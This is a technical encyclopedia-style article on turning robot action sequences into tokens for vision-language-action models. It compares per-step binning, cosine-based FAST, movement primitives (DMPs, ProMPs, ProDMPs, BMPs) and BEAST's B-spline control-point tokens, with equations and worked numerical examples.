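# B-spline and movement-primitive tokenizers for robot action sequences

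## How a robot's movements become tokens

B-spline and movement-primitive tokenizers convert a robot's movements into a short string of discrete symbols that a language model can predict. A language model works with tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a robot arm's positions vary continuously. Any robot policy built on a language model therefore needs an action tokenizer to convert movements into tokens and back. Parametric tokenizers such as these fit a smooth curve to a second or so of motion and use the curve's parameters as tokens. The best-known alternative, FAST, describes the same motion by its frequencies, much as JPEG does with images. Both approaches address weaknesses in an older, simpler scheme that rounds every number at every instant.

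### Actions and action chunks

A policy is the function that turns sensor readings into commands. The policies discussed here learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a network trains on the recorded pairs of observation and command. Each command has several action dimensions, one per controlled quantity. A single arm often has seven, such as three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. A two-armed robot with six joints and a gripper on each side has 14. The control frequency, which is the number of commands per second, varies between datasets. It is 5 Hz in BridgeV2, 15 Hz in DROID (a large collection of single-arm demonstrations) and 50 Hz for the two-armed shirt-folding robot tested in *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025).

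Most current policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. According to Pertsch and colleagues, this makes the motion more consistent over time and reduces the compounding of small errors. The robot executes the whole chunk or only its first part, takes new images and predicts the next chunk. Their DROID policy, for example, predicts 15 steps and executes either 8 or all 15. Each replanning step creates a boundary between two chunks, and chunking alone does not guarantee that the motion is continuous there.

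The numbers in a chunk can be absolute actions, which are commanded positions, or delta actions, which are commanded changes in position. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes step-wise deltas, measured from the preceding step, from chunk-wise deltas, measured from the robot's state at the start of the chunk. Step-wise deltas must be summed to recover a path, so an error in the first shifts every later position. In the worst case, summing over k steps amplifies the prediction error by about (2k + 1)/π, a factor of about 10 for 15 steps and 32 for 50. Absolute actions and chunk-wise deltas do not amplify the error.

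In more than 13,000 trials on real robots, Feng and colleagues found that delta actions consistently did better than absolute ones, as long as the deltas were chunk-wise. Their policies output continuous numbers, so the result may not carry over to tokens. The distinction still matters when fitting curves to actions, because a curve through absolute positions is the path itself, while a curve through step-wise deltas is closer to the path's velocity, and the same wobble in each affects the arm differently.

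### Vision-language-action models and their two ways of decoding

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, that is further trained on robot demonstrations. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put carrot in bowl" and outputs actions. RT-2 introduced this approach in 2023, and OpenVLA, an openly available model, followed in 2024. To make room for actions, Pertsch and colleagues overwrite the least used entries in the model's vocabulary with action tokens.

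Some VLAs, including π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, produce actions without tokens. They attach a separate network that generates continuous actions by gradually refining random noise (diffusion or flow matching). *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons for preferring tokens. Tokens keep the next-token interface for which the language model was built, and a probability distribution over tokens can represent several valid movements at once. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained by regression tends towards the average, which runs into the obstacle. It is less settled whether the tokens need a special design. In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) prompt an unmodified vision-language model to write its actions as ordinary numerals. They report results competitive with purpose-built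 models, though only with a careful recipe for training and testing.

A model can produce action tokens by autoregressive decoding, in which it predicts one token, appends it to the input and predicts the next. A chunk of K tokens therefore requires K passes through the network, and the delay grows with K. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds for a one-second chunk of 30 to 60 tokens, against 100 milliseconds for the diffusion version of π0 on the same type of graphics card. Part of that gap arises because the autoregressive model uses a larger network for decoding. *FASTer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two seconds of whole-body motion requires 150 to 200 FAST tokens, which take roughly three seconds to generate.

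Parallel decoding predicts all tokens in a single pass. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) feed the model a row of empty placeholders and read the whole action chunk from those positions. Their model, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs chunks of eight steps with seven dimensions each. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a later comparison on a UR5 arm, cites speed-ups of up to 26 times over the original OpenVLA from parallel decoding and chunking together. OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous values, but the same method works for discrete tokens. The number of placeholders must be known in advance, which favours tokenizers with fixed-length output. Because all tokens are predicted together, none can depend on the value chosen for another.

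### Binning, and what it costs

The standard way to make tokens, used in RT-2 and OpenVLA among others, is per-step binning. It rescales each action dimension's range in the training data to run from −1 to 1 and divides it into equal bins, most often 256. Every number in the chunk becomes the index of its bin, and decoding turns each index back into a representative value from that bin, such as its centre. Each dimension at each step gets its own token, so one second of movement takes 15 × 7 = 105 tokens for a seven-dimensional arm at 15 Hz and 50 × 14 = 700 for a 14-dimensional robot at 50 Hz. At the 12 to 25 milliseconds per token that Pertsch and colleagues measured for FAST, decoding 700 tokens one after another would take on the order of ten seconds.

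Binning is accurate. Each bin is 2/256 wide, or about 0.008, so rounding a value to the bin's centre moves it by at most 0.004 on a scale of length 2. Chen and colleagues measured an average error of 0.0025 for binning, well below that of the typical learned tokenizer in their study. Problems arise when a model has to learn to predict the tokens.

Pertsch and colleagues isolated the problem with a toy task. They generated sets of four random points and the cubic spline (a smooth curve made of third-degree polynomial pieces) that passes through each set. They sampled each curve at regular steps and binned the samples into 256 values, which a small autoregressive transformer had to predict from the four points. They repeated the experiment on the same curves at sampling rates from 25 to 800 steps per curve. The model predicted well at low rates, but its error rose steeply as sampling became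 denser, until it repeated the first action for the whole sequence. The underlying task was no harder at high rates, since four points determine the curve at any sampling rate.

The training objective explains this. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the true tokens before it, so how much it can learn from a token depends on how much information that token adds to the earlier ones. Suppose a joint sweeps its full range, all 256 bins, at constant speed within one chunk. With 25 steps, each token is about ten bins from the last, so the model has to predict where the motion is going. With 800 steps, the value moves by a third of a bin per step, so about two tokens in three repeat the one before. A model that always copies the previous token is then usually right and never off by more than one bin, so training does little to make it use the four points. When the model later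 generates a curve from its own output, it keeps copying the first token and produces a flat line.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real robots, because no arm in the FAST tests receives anything close to 800 commands per second. In *BEAST*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar toy task with 100 steps per curve. Binning worked fairly well there when the model predicted whole chunks, with a mean squared error of 0.0009, compared with 0.0215 for binning one step at a time and 0.0004 for their B-spline tokens. The errors varied so much between test curves that the gap between 0.0009 and 0.0004 means little. On physical robots, however, the policies that Pertsch and colleagues trained with binning made no progress at clearing a table at 20 Hz or folding shirts at 50 Hz. The toy task probably exaggerates the sampling rate at which copying takes over, but the failure does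 occur at rates that robots use.

Binning can work well enough when chunks are short. Chen and colleagues tested it on Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, using chunks of eight steps and seven dimensions, or 56 tokens. The binned policy succeeded in about 68% of trials, comparable to policies using their learned tokenizers with eight tokens per chunk. They then had a policy predict only the first eight of the 56 tokens, which cover the first step and one dimension of the second, and filled in the rest from the closest match in the training data. This policy still succeeded in 51% of trials when the robot executed four steps of each chunk, and in 28% when it executed all eight.

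They also point out that in the training data the first eight tokens almost always identify the full sequence. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it sounds, because eight tokens with 256 values each allow 2⁶⁴ combinations. Hardly any two of the some 180,000 recorded sequences would share a prefix by chance, regardless of the tokens that followed. The success rates are better evidence, since they show that one seventh of the tokens held most of what the policy needed, at least over the first few steps.

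### A trajectory as basis functions times weights

If neighbouring steps carry nearly the same information, a tokenizer can describe the chunk with fewer numbers that each carry more. For example, when a joint turns at constant speed for one second at 50 Hz, binning uses 50 tokens, but two numbers, a starting value and a slope, are enough to determine the motion.

The general form of this idea covers nearly everything that follows. Take one action dimension over a chunk of T steps and write the values as a column y. Choose N basis functions, which are fixed curves over the chunk, and put their values at the T steps into the columns of a matrix Φ. The trajectory is then a weighted sum of those curves:

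y = Φw

where w holds the N weights. To encode a recorded chunk a, one finds the weights that bring Φw closest to a, usually by least squares, and rounds them to a set of allowed values ŵ. To decode, one computes Φŵ. A tokenizer of this kind is a choice of basis plus a choice of rounding, sometimes with a lossless packing step at the end. With several action dimensions, the same procedure runs on each of them separately.

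The reconstruction error splits accordingly. For an ordinary least-squares fit,

‖a − Φŵ‖² = ‖a − Φw‖² + ‖Φ(w − ŵ)‖²

The first term on the right is the error from what the basis cannot express, and the second is the error from rounding. Binning is the special case in which Φ is the identity matrix, so each step has its own weight and the first term is zero. A more compact basis uses far fewer weights but introduces some error of the first kind.

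FAST uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents a chunk as a weighted sum of cosines of rising frequency, each spanning the whole chunk. BEAST uses B-splines, whose basis functions are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. Each bump is non-zero for only a limited stretch of time, and the weights on the bumps are called control points. Movement primitives, an older idea from robotics, describe a whole movement with a few weights and usually a goal. The weights either combine basis functions to give the path directly or shape a force that acts on a damped spring as it settles towards the goal.

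These options are closely related. Zhou and colleagues observe that an ordinary action chunk is a B-spline of degree zero, a piecewise-constant curve with one control point per step. Binning and B-spline tokens therefore differ in two settings, the degree of the polynomial pieces and the number of control points. Learned tokenizers don't fit this description, because a neural network replaces Φ and the effect of one token may depend on all the others.

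### Four questions and three benchmarks

Four questions separate the representations.

- How much of the trajectory does one token change? If a policy gets weight n wrong by an amount δ, the path shifts by δ times column n of Φ, so the shape of that column determines where the damage lands.
- How smooth is the motion, both inside a chunk and at the seam between two chunks?
- How many tokens does a chunk take, and at what reconstruction error?
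- How often do robots complete their tasks with policies that predict these tokens?

Chen and colleagues compared 22 learned tokenizers and found that poor reconstruction reliably ruined a policy, but good reconstruction did not guarantee a successful one. In one large subset, tokenizers with larger errors tended to yield more successful policies, with rank correlations between error and success of 0.35 to 0.50 on three tasks. None of the 22 used a spline or cosine basis, but the finding is still a reason not to rank tokenizers by reconstruction error alone.

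Much of the evidence on task success comes from simulation, and three benchmarks appear often. LIBERO has 130 tasks for one Franka Panda arm, and most papers report success rates on four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). CALVIN has 34 tabletop tasks for the same arm. The policy receives five instructions in a row, and the usual score is the average number it completes. RoboCasa has household tasks in simulated kitchens.

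## Movement primitives as a compact description of motion

A movement primitive is a parametric formula for a whole movement, such as a grasp or the swing of a bat. Since the early 2000s, roboticists have used primitives to store a demonstration in a few dozen numbers and then replay it faster, slower or towards a different target. Changing a primitive's goal or duration can require changing only one number, whereas a policy that outputs chunks of binned actions has to predict a new chunk to reach a different endpoint. Dynamic movement primitives (DMPs) get this flexibility from the physics of a spring, and probabilistic movement primitives (ProMPs) get it from the statistics of several demonstrations.

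### A damped spring with a learned force

A DMP generates a movement by simulating a spring. In *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013) start from a damped spring that pulls the position y of one action dimension towards a goal g:

τż = α(β(g − y) − z) + f

τẏ = z

Here z is the velocity multiplied by τ, the constants α and β set the stiffness and damping, and τ sets the time scale. If the forcing term f is zero and β = α/4, the spring is critically damped, so from rest y moves to g without overshooting. Every such movement has the same plain shape. The forcing term supplies the rest:

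f(x) = x (g − y₀) Σᵢ ψᵢ(x)wᵢ / Σᵢ ψᵢ(x)

The ψᵢ are fixed Gaussian bumps, the wᵢ are the weights to be learned, and y₀ is the starting position. The phase variable x stands in for time. It starts at 1 and decays towards 0 according to

τẋ = −αₓx

where αₓ is another positive constant. Each bump has its centre at a different value of x, so the bumps become active one after another as x falls. A robot with several joints uses one phase for all of them and a separate spring and set of weights for each, which keeps the joints in step.

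The motion converges to the goal g because the forcing term f contains the factor x. The weighted average of the wᵢ is bounded and x decays to zero, so f also goes to zero whatever the weights are, leaving only the spring, which settles at g. A policy that predicts a bad weight therefore changes the path but not its final endpoint. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, so the arm may not have reached g when a one-second chunk ends.

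Speed depends on τ alone. Doubling τ makes the arm trace the same path in twice the time. With one set of weights, Ijspeert and colleagues generated versions of a movement lasting from about 0.15 to 1.7 seconds. The factor (g − y₀) scales the size of the movement. In their demonstration, they trained a DMP to write a cursive "a" from a recording on a digitizing tablet. When they moved the goal far away, the DMP wrote a larger "a" of the same shape. Without the factor, the letter looked more like a "u".

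The factor g − y₀ also causes trouble when a joint starts and ends at the same position. It is then zero, so the forcing term vanishes and the joint cannot move. One remedy divides the factor by the start-to-goal distance in the original demonstration, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. But if that distance was zero and the constant is 0.0001, later moving the goal by 0.01 multiplies the forcing term by 100. Ijspeert and colleagues suggest scaling by the overall amplitude of the movement instead, which makes the scaling less exact but the behaviour safer.

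Fitting a DMP takes one demonstration. The last recorded position gives g, the first gives y₀, and the duration gives τ. Rearranging the spring equation then gives the force that would have produced the recording:

f_target = τ²ÿ − α(β(g − y) − τẏ)

The weights enter f linearly, so a weighted regression finds each of them with a single division. In one example, 20 weights reproduced a movement that reverses direction almost exactly. The fit also requires the acceleration ÿ, which usually has to be computed by differentiating recorded positions twice, and this amplifies noise. At 50 Hz, jitter of 0.001 radians can produce a spurious acceleration of up to 4 × 0.001/0.02² = 10 radians per second squared, so real recordings need smoothing first.

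### A distribution over weights

ProMPs drop the spring. In *Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues (2013) write the position at time t directly as basis functions times weights, and put a Gaussian distribution over the weights:

yₜ = φₜᵀw + ε,  w ~ N(μ, Σ)

The vector φₜ holds the values of the basis functions at time t, and ε is small observation noise. For non-repeating movements, the basis functions are Gaussian bumps, normalized to sum to 1 at every instant. The movement is still the weighted sum Φw, but w now has a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes a family of movements. At time t, the family has mean φₜᵀμ and variance φₜᵀΣφₜ plus the noise variance.

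The covariance matrix Σ records which weights vary together, across time and across joints. For example, if people who begin a reach with a high elbow also tend to finish it with a turned wrist, Σ records that correlation. Estimating Σ takes several demonstrations, whereas a DMP needs only one. Σ is also much less compact than the weights themselves. With ten weights for each of seven joints, a single movement is 70 numbers, but a full Σ has 2,485 distinct entries.

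In return, adapting a movement becomes a calculation in probability. Suppose the arm must pass through position y* at time t, with a tolerance of variance s². Conditioning the Gaussian on this via-point gives

K = Σφₜ / (φₜᵀΣφₜ + s²)

μ_new = μ + K(y* − φₜᵀμ)

Σ_new = Σ − KφₜᵀΣ

For example, one joint's motion might be described by two weights, the first governing the early part of the movement and the second the late part. In the demonstrations, the weights average 0 and 1, with variances of 0.01 and 0.09 and a covariance of 0.01. The early part therefore varies less than the late part, and the two are mildly correlated. Halfway through, both basis functions equal 0.5, so the expected position is 0.5. Requiring the joint to be at exactly 0.8 at that point means setting s² = 0.

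Multiplying Σ by (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.01, 0.05), and the variance at the midpoint is 0.03, so K is (1/3, 5/3). The shortfall of 0.3 raises the first weight by 0.1, to 0.1, and the second by 0.5, to 1.5. Their average is then 0.8, as required. The second, later weight receives most of the correction because it varied more across the demonstrations. With a tolerance of s² = 0.03, the correction would be half as large, and the joint would pass through 0.65.

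In the exact case, conditioning also reduces the variance of both weights to about 0.0067 and changes their covariance to −0.0067. The weights are now perfectly anticorrelated, since any rise in one requires an equal fall in the other to keep the midpoint at 0.8.

Paraschos and colleagues point out that such changes stay within the range of the demonstrations, which DMPs do not ensure when their goal moves. *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021) applies the same conditioning continually, updating the forecast of how a movement will continue as new observations arrive.

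A ProMP has no internal dynamics that tie a new movement to the arm's current position and velocity, so when a policy replans partway through a movement, the new path can start away from the arm's current position.

### Solving the spring equation once

DMPs start exactly at the robot's current state but produce a path only through step-by-step simulation, which makes it hard to relate a distribution over weights to a distribution over paths. *A Probabilistic Representation for Dynamic Movement Primitives* (Meier and Schaal, 2016) recasts the DMP as a linear dynamical system with control inputs, so standard filtering methods can be used to compare sensor readings with the expected movement and detect a failing execution. *ProDMPs* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for this simulation.

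Their starting point is that the spring equation is linear in the position, the weights and the goal, so its solution is a sum of separate contributions. Write a for α/2τ. For a movement that starts at position y_b with velocity v_b, the critically damped solution is

y(t) = (1 + at)e^(−at) y_b + t e^(−at) v_b + [1 − (1 + at)e^(−at)] g + Σᵢ Φᵢ(t)wᵢ

The first two terms account for the starting position and velocity, and both decay to zero. The third grows from 0 to g as the spring settles. Each Φᵢ is the path the spring would follow from rest if only bump i pushed on it, with a weight of one. The integrals for Φᵢ have no closed form for arbitrary bumps, so Li and colleagues compute them numerically once and reuse them for every trajectory. This leaves a ProMP-style sum of basis functions and weights at run time, with the goal as one more weight. A Gaussian over the weights then gives a Gaussian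 over paths, all of which start at the robot's current position and velocity.

ProDMPs keep the path linear in the weights and goal, but they lose the ability to scale a movement with its goal. Ijspeert and colleagues multiply the forcing term by g − y₀, the displacement from start to goal, which would make the path depend on products of weights and goal. ProDMPs omit this factor, so a distant goal no longer enlarges the whole movement, and the cursive "a" would lose its shape. This matters less when a neural network predicts new weights for each situation.

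Using precomputed basis functions instead of numerical integration cut the time to generate a six-second, two-dimensional trajectory at 1,000 steps per second from 0.6 seconds to 0.00013 seconds. The time to train a network to write digits from images fell from 105 minutes to 10. To train on whole distributions, Li and colleagues avoid computing the full covariance of the path, which for 50 steps and 14 dimensions would be a 700 × 700 matrix. They instead draw random pairs of time steps and compute the joint likelihood of each pair, which needs only a 28 × 28 matrix and still captures correlation over time.

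One simulated test of replanning with a ProDMP had an arm push a box to a target position and orientation. The model learned from 225 demonstrations and predicted the next half second of motion each time it replanned. When the arm followed the mean prediction, the box ended up 9.2 and 7.1 mm from the target along the two axes, compared with 4.2 and 4.8 mm for the human demonstrators. Without replanning, the errors rose to 62 and 56 mm. A neural network that predicts a separate mean and variance for every instant was about as accurate as the ProDMP, but its path jumped whenever it replanned, so its average squared acceleration was 800, compared with 3.3 for the ProDMP.

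In a second test, a real arm had to pick up an object after someone had moved it. The arm succeeded in 87 of 100 attempts when it followed the mean prediction.

The box-pushing model used 25 basis functions per dimension for half a second of motion. At 50 Hz, that would be as many weights as raw actions, so ProDMPs were useful in this experiment because they were smooth and easy to replan, not because they shortened the description.

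### Replacing the basis with B-splines

Two years later, some of the same researchers replaced the ProDMP basis. *BMP* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists four problems with it. A ProDMP can fix a movement's starting state but not its final state. Its basis functions differ greatly in magnitude and need rescaling before reinforcement learning works well. They also overlap throughout the movement, so changing one weight alters the whole path. Finally, a ProDMP's path wiggles slightly when it should hold a position partway through a movement.

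Their B-spline movement primitives (BMPs) keep the ProMP formula and its Gaussian over weights but use B-splines as the basis functions, so the weights are now control points. A clamped B-spline starts exactly at its first control point, and the gap between its first two sets its initial velocity. For a movement that must start at position y₀ with velocity v₀,

c₀ = y₀,  c₁ = c₀ + (Δ/p)v₀

where p is the degree of the polynomial pieces and Δ is the length of a knot span. With cubic pieces, knot spans of 0.1 seconds and an initial velocity of 0.6 radians per second, the second control point must lie 0.02 radians beyond the first. The last two control points fix the end of the movement in the same way. A network then has to learn only those in between. Liao and colleagues also subtract the starting position before learning, because control points measured from the current position vary less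 from one movement to another. In their experience this improved learning considerably.

Other groups turned to B-splines at about the same time. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used B-spline primitives to plan movements under safety constraints, with a second spline to control timing along the path. *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024), which generates robot motion plans with a diffusion model, used B-splines rather than ProMPs or ProDMPs, partly because a B-spline stays within the region spanned by its control points. A planner can therefore impose limits on a few coefficients instead of checking the entire path.

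The evidence that BMPs work better is mixed. On 20,000 recorded digit-writing movements, BMPs fitted the paths with lower error than ProMPs or ProDMPs. Liao and colleagues then trained a simulated seven-joint arm to push a box, using nine basis functions for each representation. With a learning algorithm that updates the policy from the result of the whole episode, BMPs reached a higher success rate than ProDMPs. With another that assigns credit to segments of the trajectory, the two reached about the same success rate, and ProDMPs learned faster at first. Liao and colleagues suspect that the ProDMP's goal term helped early in training by linking all parts of the movement. If they are right, a basis function that spans the entire movement can help learning, although they also criticize ProDMPs for having one. BMPs had a clearer advantage at the end of the push, where they came to rest as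 prescribed, which ProDMPs could not guarantee.

### Primitives as the output of a policy

Most learning systems that output primitive weights belong to episodic reinforcement learning. The learner observes the situation once, draws a set of weights, executes the whole resulting trajectory and receives a single return, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action at every time step. Because the random variation is in the weights, each trial is a smooth variant of the movement, while noise added at every step makes an arm jitter. However, the single return gives little information about which part of the movement was good, and a trajectory fixed at the start cannot respond to unexpected events.

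Later systems address both weaknesses. MP3, which Liao and colleagues cite as an episodic method, lets the policy replan with movement primitives. TOP-ERL deals with credit assignment by having a ProDMP policy output full trajectories and a transformer estimate the return of fixed-length segments within each one, according to *Chunking the Critic* (2025). TOP-ERL reportedly outperformed earlier episodic methods and step-based ones on manipulation benchmarks. *MoRe-ERL* (2025) generates its motion with BMPs, partly because they can satisfy any number of conditions on position, velocity and higher derivatives at the transition between movements.

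Some imitation-learning methods combine movement primitives with diffusion models. *Movement Primitive Diffusion* (2023), by Scheikl and colleagues, is designed for handling deformable objects gently. Its network refines random noise into ProDMP parameters instead of a list of actions. Successive action sequences join smoothly because the ProDMP formula takes the current position and velocity as inputs. However, the refinement takes many passes through the network, and *FODMP* (2026) argues that this loses the speed advantage of predicting actions in chunks. It instead trains a model to produce the ProDMP parameters in one step.

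Movement primitives can encode more than positions. The survey *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026) describes DMPs that store torques alongside the path, so an arm can track accurately and still yield on contact. *Use the Force, Bot!* (2024) presents a force-aware version of ProDMPs that replans in response to events.

### Why primitive weights have not become a vocabulary

All of these policies output continuous numbers. No published VLA appears to round DMP, ProMP or ProDMP weights to a fixed vocabulary and predict them as tokens, though one may exist. When Zhou and colleagues introduced their B-spline tokenizer BEAST in 2025, they observed that earlier work had used movement primitives mainly in reinforcement learning and only as continuous representations.

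*Language Movement Primitives* (2026) is the closest approach from the language-model side. It connects a vision-language model to a robot through DMPs. At each step, the high-level policy supplies the weights and goal of the next movement, and the spring equation turns them into a path. A weight's effect on the path is easy to interpret, which is hardly true of an arbitrary codebook entry, and the design takes advantage of this. But its action space consists of continuous weights and goals, with no dedicated action tokens.

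A tokenizer could in principle quantize the weights by fitting them and then binning each one, just as per-step binning does with raw actions. The rescaling that comes with binning would correct for the differences in magnitude that Liao and colleagues found among ProDMP basis functions. Overlap between basis functions is harder to handle. When two of them are nearly alike, a least-squares fit can give them large weights of opposite sign, because it can produce some detail of the path only from the small difference between them.

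Suppose the best fit uses 50 times one function minus 49 times a nearly identical one, for a path about 1 unit high, and weights in the dataset range from −50 to 50. Each of 256 bins is then 0.39 wide, and rounding can shift each weight by almost 0.2. If both errors move the path in the same direction, it is off by nearly 0.4, over a third of its height. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows how rounding the weights can make an accurate representation poor. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, would reduce the problem but fit the path less closely. Rotating the weights into uncorrelated combinations would also help, and a ProMP already has the covariance matrix needed to do this. With that rotation, the tokenizer would depend on its training data, and each token would represent a pattern over the whole chunk.

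Correlation between weights causes a separate difficulty when a policy predicts the weights. A ProMP's strength is that its weights vary together, but a model with parallel decoding picks each token without conditioning on the others. Li and colleagues' box-pushing test gives a rough idea of the resulting error. Random samples from the ProDMP, which models correlation, missed the target by 19 and 18 mm, while samples from a model that treats every instant as independent missed by 72 and 81 mm. The second model's mean prediction was about as good as the ProDMP's, so a policy that always takes the most likely token might avoid much of this error. Autoregressive decoding can also represent the correlations, but it needs one network pass per token.

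The spring itself is poorly suited to short chunks. A DMP describes a movement that comes to rest at a goal, but a one-second chunk often ends with the arm still moving. The fit then has to place g somewhere the arm is not going, so g no longer represents the movement's intended endpoint. Guaranteed convergence to g is also of little use if the policy replaces the movement before it gets there.

This last objection does not apply to ProMP weights, and their normalized basis functions avoid the differences in scale. They would probably be the easiest of the classical primitives to quantize. The benefit is less clear, since B-splines offer the same linear formula with less overlap and an exact starting point. BMP weights are B-spline control points, so in that sense a movement-primitive vocabulary exists. Four of the five researchers behind BMP later worked on BEAST, which rounds each control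 point to one of 256 values and uses the results as tokens.

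## B-spline control points as tokens

BEAST, the B-spline Encoded Action Sequence Tokenizer of Zhou and colleagues, converts an action chunk into control points and back without a neural network. A fixed formula determines how each token affects the path, so most of BEAST's properties follow from those of B-splines.

### Knots, degree and basis functions

The polynomial pieces of a B-spline meet at the knots, a list of times in non-decreasing order, k₀ ≤ k₁ ≤ k₂ and so on. The degree p is the highest power of time in each piece, so degree 1 gives straight segments and degree 3 gives cubics. With time u rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the chunk, the curve is a weighted sum of basis functions:

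y(u) = Σₙ cₙ Bₙ,ₚ(u),  n = 0, …, N − 1

The weights cₙ are the N control points. A spline of degree p with N control points needs N + p + 1 knots.

The Cox–de Boor recursion builds the basis functions, starting from degree 0. There, each function is a box that equals 1 on one knot span and 0 everywhere else:

Bₙ,₀(u) = 1 if kₙ ≤ u < kₙ₊₁, and 0 otherwise

Each higher degree blends two neighbouring functions of the degree below:

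Bₙ,ₚ(u) = [(u − kₙ)/(kₙ₊ₚ − kₙ)] Bₙ,ₚ₋₁(u) + [(kₙ₊ₚ₊₁ − u)/(kₙ₊ₚ₊₁ − kₙ₊₁)] Bₙ₊₁,ₚ₋₁(u)

This is the standard form, which also appears in *Continuous Trajectory Optimization via B-splines for Multi-jointed Robotic Systems* (2022). The BEAST paper writes the second fraction as one minus (u − kₙ₊₁)/(kₙ₊ₚ₊₁ − kₙ₊₁) and gives the label p − 1 to fractions that use p, but the result is the same.

With evenly spaced knots, the degree-0 boxes become triangles at degree 1 and rounded bumps from degree 2 upwards. With knots at 0, 1, 2 and 3, two triangles overlap between 1 and 2, and both equal 0.5 at u = 1.5. The recursion multiplies each by 1.5/2 and adds the results, which gives the quadratic bump its peak value of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each increase in degree widens the support by one span, so a function of degree p is non-zero on at most p + 1 spans. A higher degree also makes the curve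 smoother, because a spline of degree p has p − 1 continuous derivatives where the knots are distinct. A cubic path with distinct knots therefore has no jumps in velocity or acceleration.

The basis functions sum to one at every instant within the chunk. The degree-zero boxes sum to one because u lies in exactly one span. Each time the degree rises by one, each old function contributes to two new ones. Bₙ,ₚ₋₁ enters Bₙ,ₚ with weight (u − kₙ)/(kₙ₊ₚ − kₙ) and Bₙ₋₁,ₚ with weight (kₙ₊ₚ − u)/(kₙ₊ₚ − kₙ). These weights add up to one, so the total stays the same.

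The basis functions are also never negative. Every position on the path is therefore a weighted average of at most p + 1 control points, and the path stays within the range of the control points. But the control points can lie well outside the range of the path. If one control point of a cubic spline with evenly spaced knots is 1 and all the others are 0, the curve peaks at 2/3. For the curve to reach 1, that control point would have to be 1.5.

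A clamped B-spline passes through its first control point, which an ordinary one generally does not, because each end knot is repeated to occur p + 1 times. *B-spline shaping for low-thrust interplanetary rendezvous* (2026) uses clamping to fix where a spacecraft's path begins and ends. The repeated knots produce 0/0 terms in the recursion, which are usually set to 0. At u = 0 the first basis function then equals 1 and all the others 0, so the curve starts at c₀. It likewise ends at the last control point at u = 1, provided the software includes the right-hand edge in the last box, because the definition above, read literally, makes every box zero there.

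### From a recorded chunk to ten tokens

Suppose a cubic spline with 10 control points has to encode a joint's turn from −0.3 to 0.7 radians over a chunk of 20 steps, with the joint at rest before and after the turn. Zhou and colleagues used this chunk length and number of control points for all their main simulated tests of BEAST with a vision-language model.

BEAST first rescales each action dimension so that the 1st percentile of its values in the dataset becomes −1 and the 99th becomes 1. If those percentiles are −0.8 and 1.2 radians, the example runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Using percentiles keeps outliers from distorting the scale. If the minimum and maximum set the scale instead, a single faulty reading of 30 radians would squeeze the joint's usual two-radian range into about 17 of the 256 available values.

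Let the rescaled recording be −0.5 + 3u² − 2u³, with u = t/20 for steps t = 1 to 20. The clamped cubic has 14 knots: four at 0, four at 1 and six evenly spaced in between. They make seven spans of just under three steps each. The values of the 10 basis functions at the 20 steps fill a matrix Φ with 20 rows and 10 columns, and ridge regression gives the control points:

c = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀa

Here *a* is the column of 20 recorded values, and the small constant λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. Since Φ depends only on the settings, a program can compute the matrix that multiplies *a* once and then encode each chunk with a single multiplication. Zhou and colleagues report that encoding a whole batch takes 3 to 5 milliseconds. *OmniSAT* (2025) and *LAST* (2026), two later methods for representing actions, fit their splines with the same regression.

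BEAST can also fix c₀ in advance at the last action of the previous chunk, so that the new path continues from there. That action corresponds to u = 0, one step before the new chunk's first action at u = 0.05. The tokenizer subtracts c₀B₀ from the recording and fits the other nine control points to the remainder. In the example, B₀ is 0.27 at the first step, 0.03 at the second and zero from the third step on, so c₀ directly affects only the first two steps.

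Rounding is the last step for a single dimension. The table is based on 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, which are 2/255 apart. Because the recording is itself a cubic, the fit is exact when λ is negligible.

| Control point | Fitted value | Token | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | −0.500 | 64 | −0.498 |
| c₁ | −0.500 | 64 | −0.498 |
| c₂ | −0.459 | 69 | −0.459 |
| c₃ | −0.310 | 88 | −0.310 |
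| c₄ | −0.109 | 114 | −0.106 |
| c₅ | 0.109 | 141 | 0.106 |
| c₆ | 0.310 | 167 | 0.310 |
| c₇ | 0.459 | 186 | 0.459 |
| c₈ | 0.500 | 191 | 0.498 |
| c₉ | 0.500 | 191 | 0.498 |

The first two control points are equal because the joint starts at rest, and the last two because it ends at rest.

Decoding replaces each token with its value and multiplies the resulting column by Φ. At step 8, for instance, only c₂ to c₅ affect the position, with weights 0.001, 0.283, 0.631 and 0.085. They give −0.146, compared with −0.148 in the recording. The largest rounding error in the table is just under 0.0035. The path's rounding error at any step is a weighted average of the control points' rounding errors, so it cannot exceed that figure, which is 0.2 degrees for this joint.

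An arm with seven action dimensions has 70 control points per chunk. BEAST interleaves them, placing the first control point of every dimension before the second of any, and so on, so the tokens follow the order of the movement. An autoregressive model therefore predicts the start of the movement in all dimensions before it predicts the end in any of them. With parallel decoding, the order only determines which placeholder stands for which control point.

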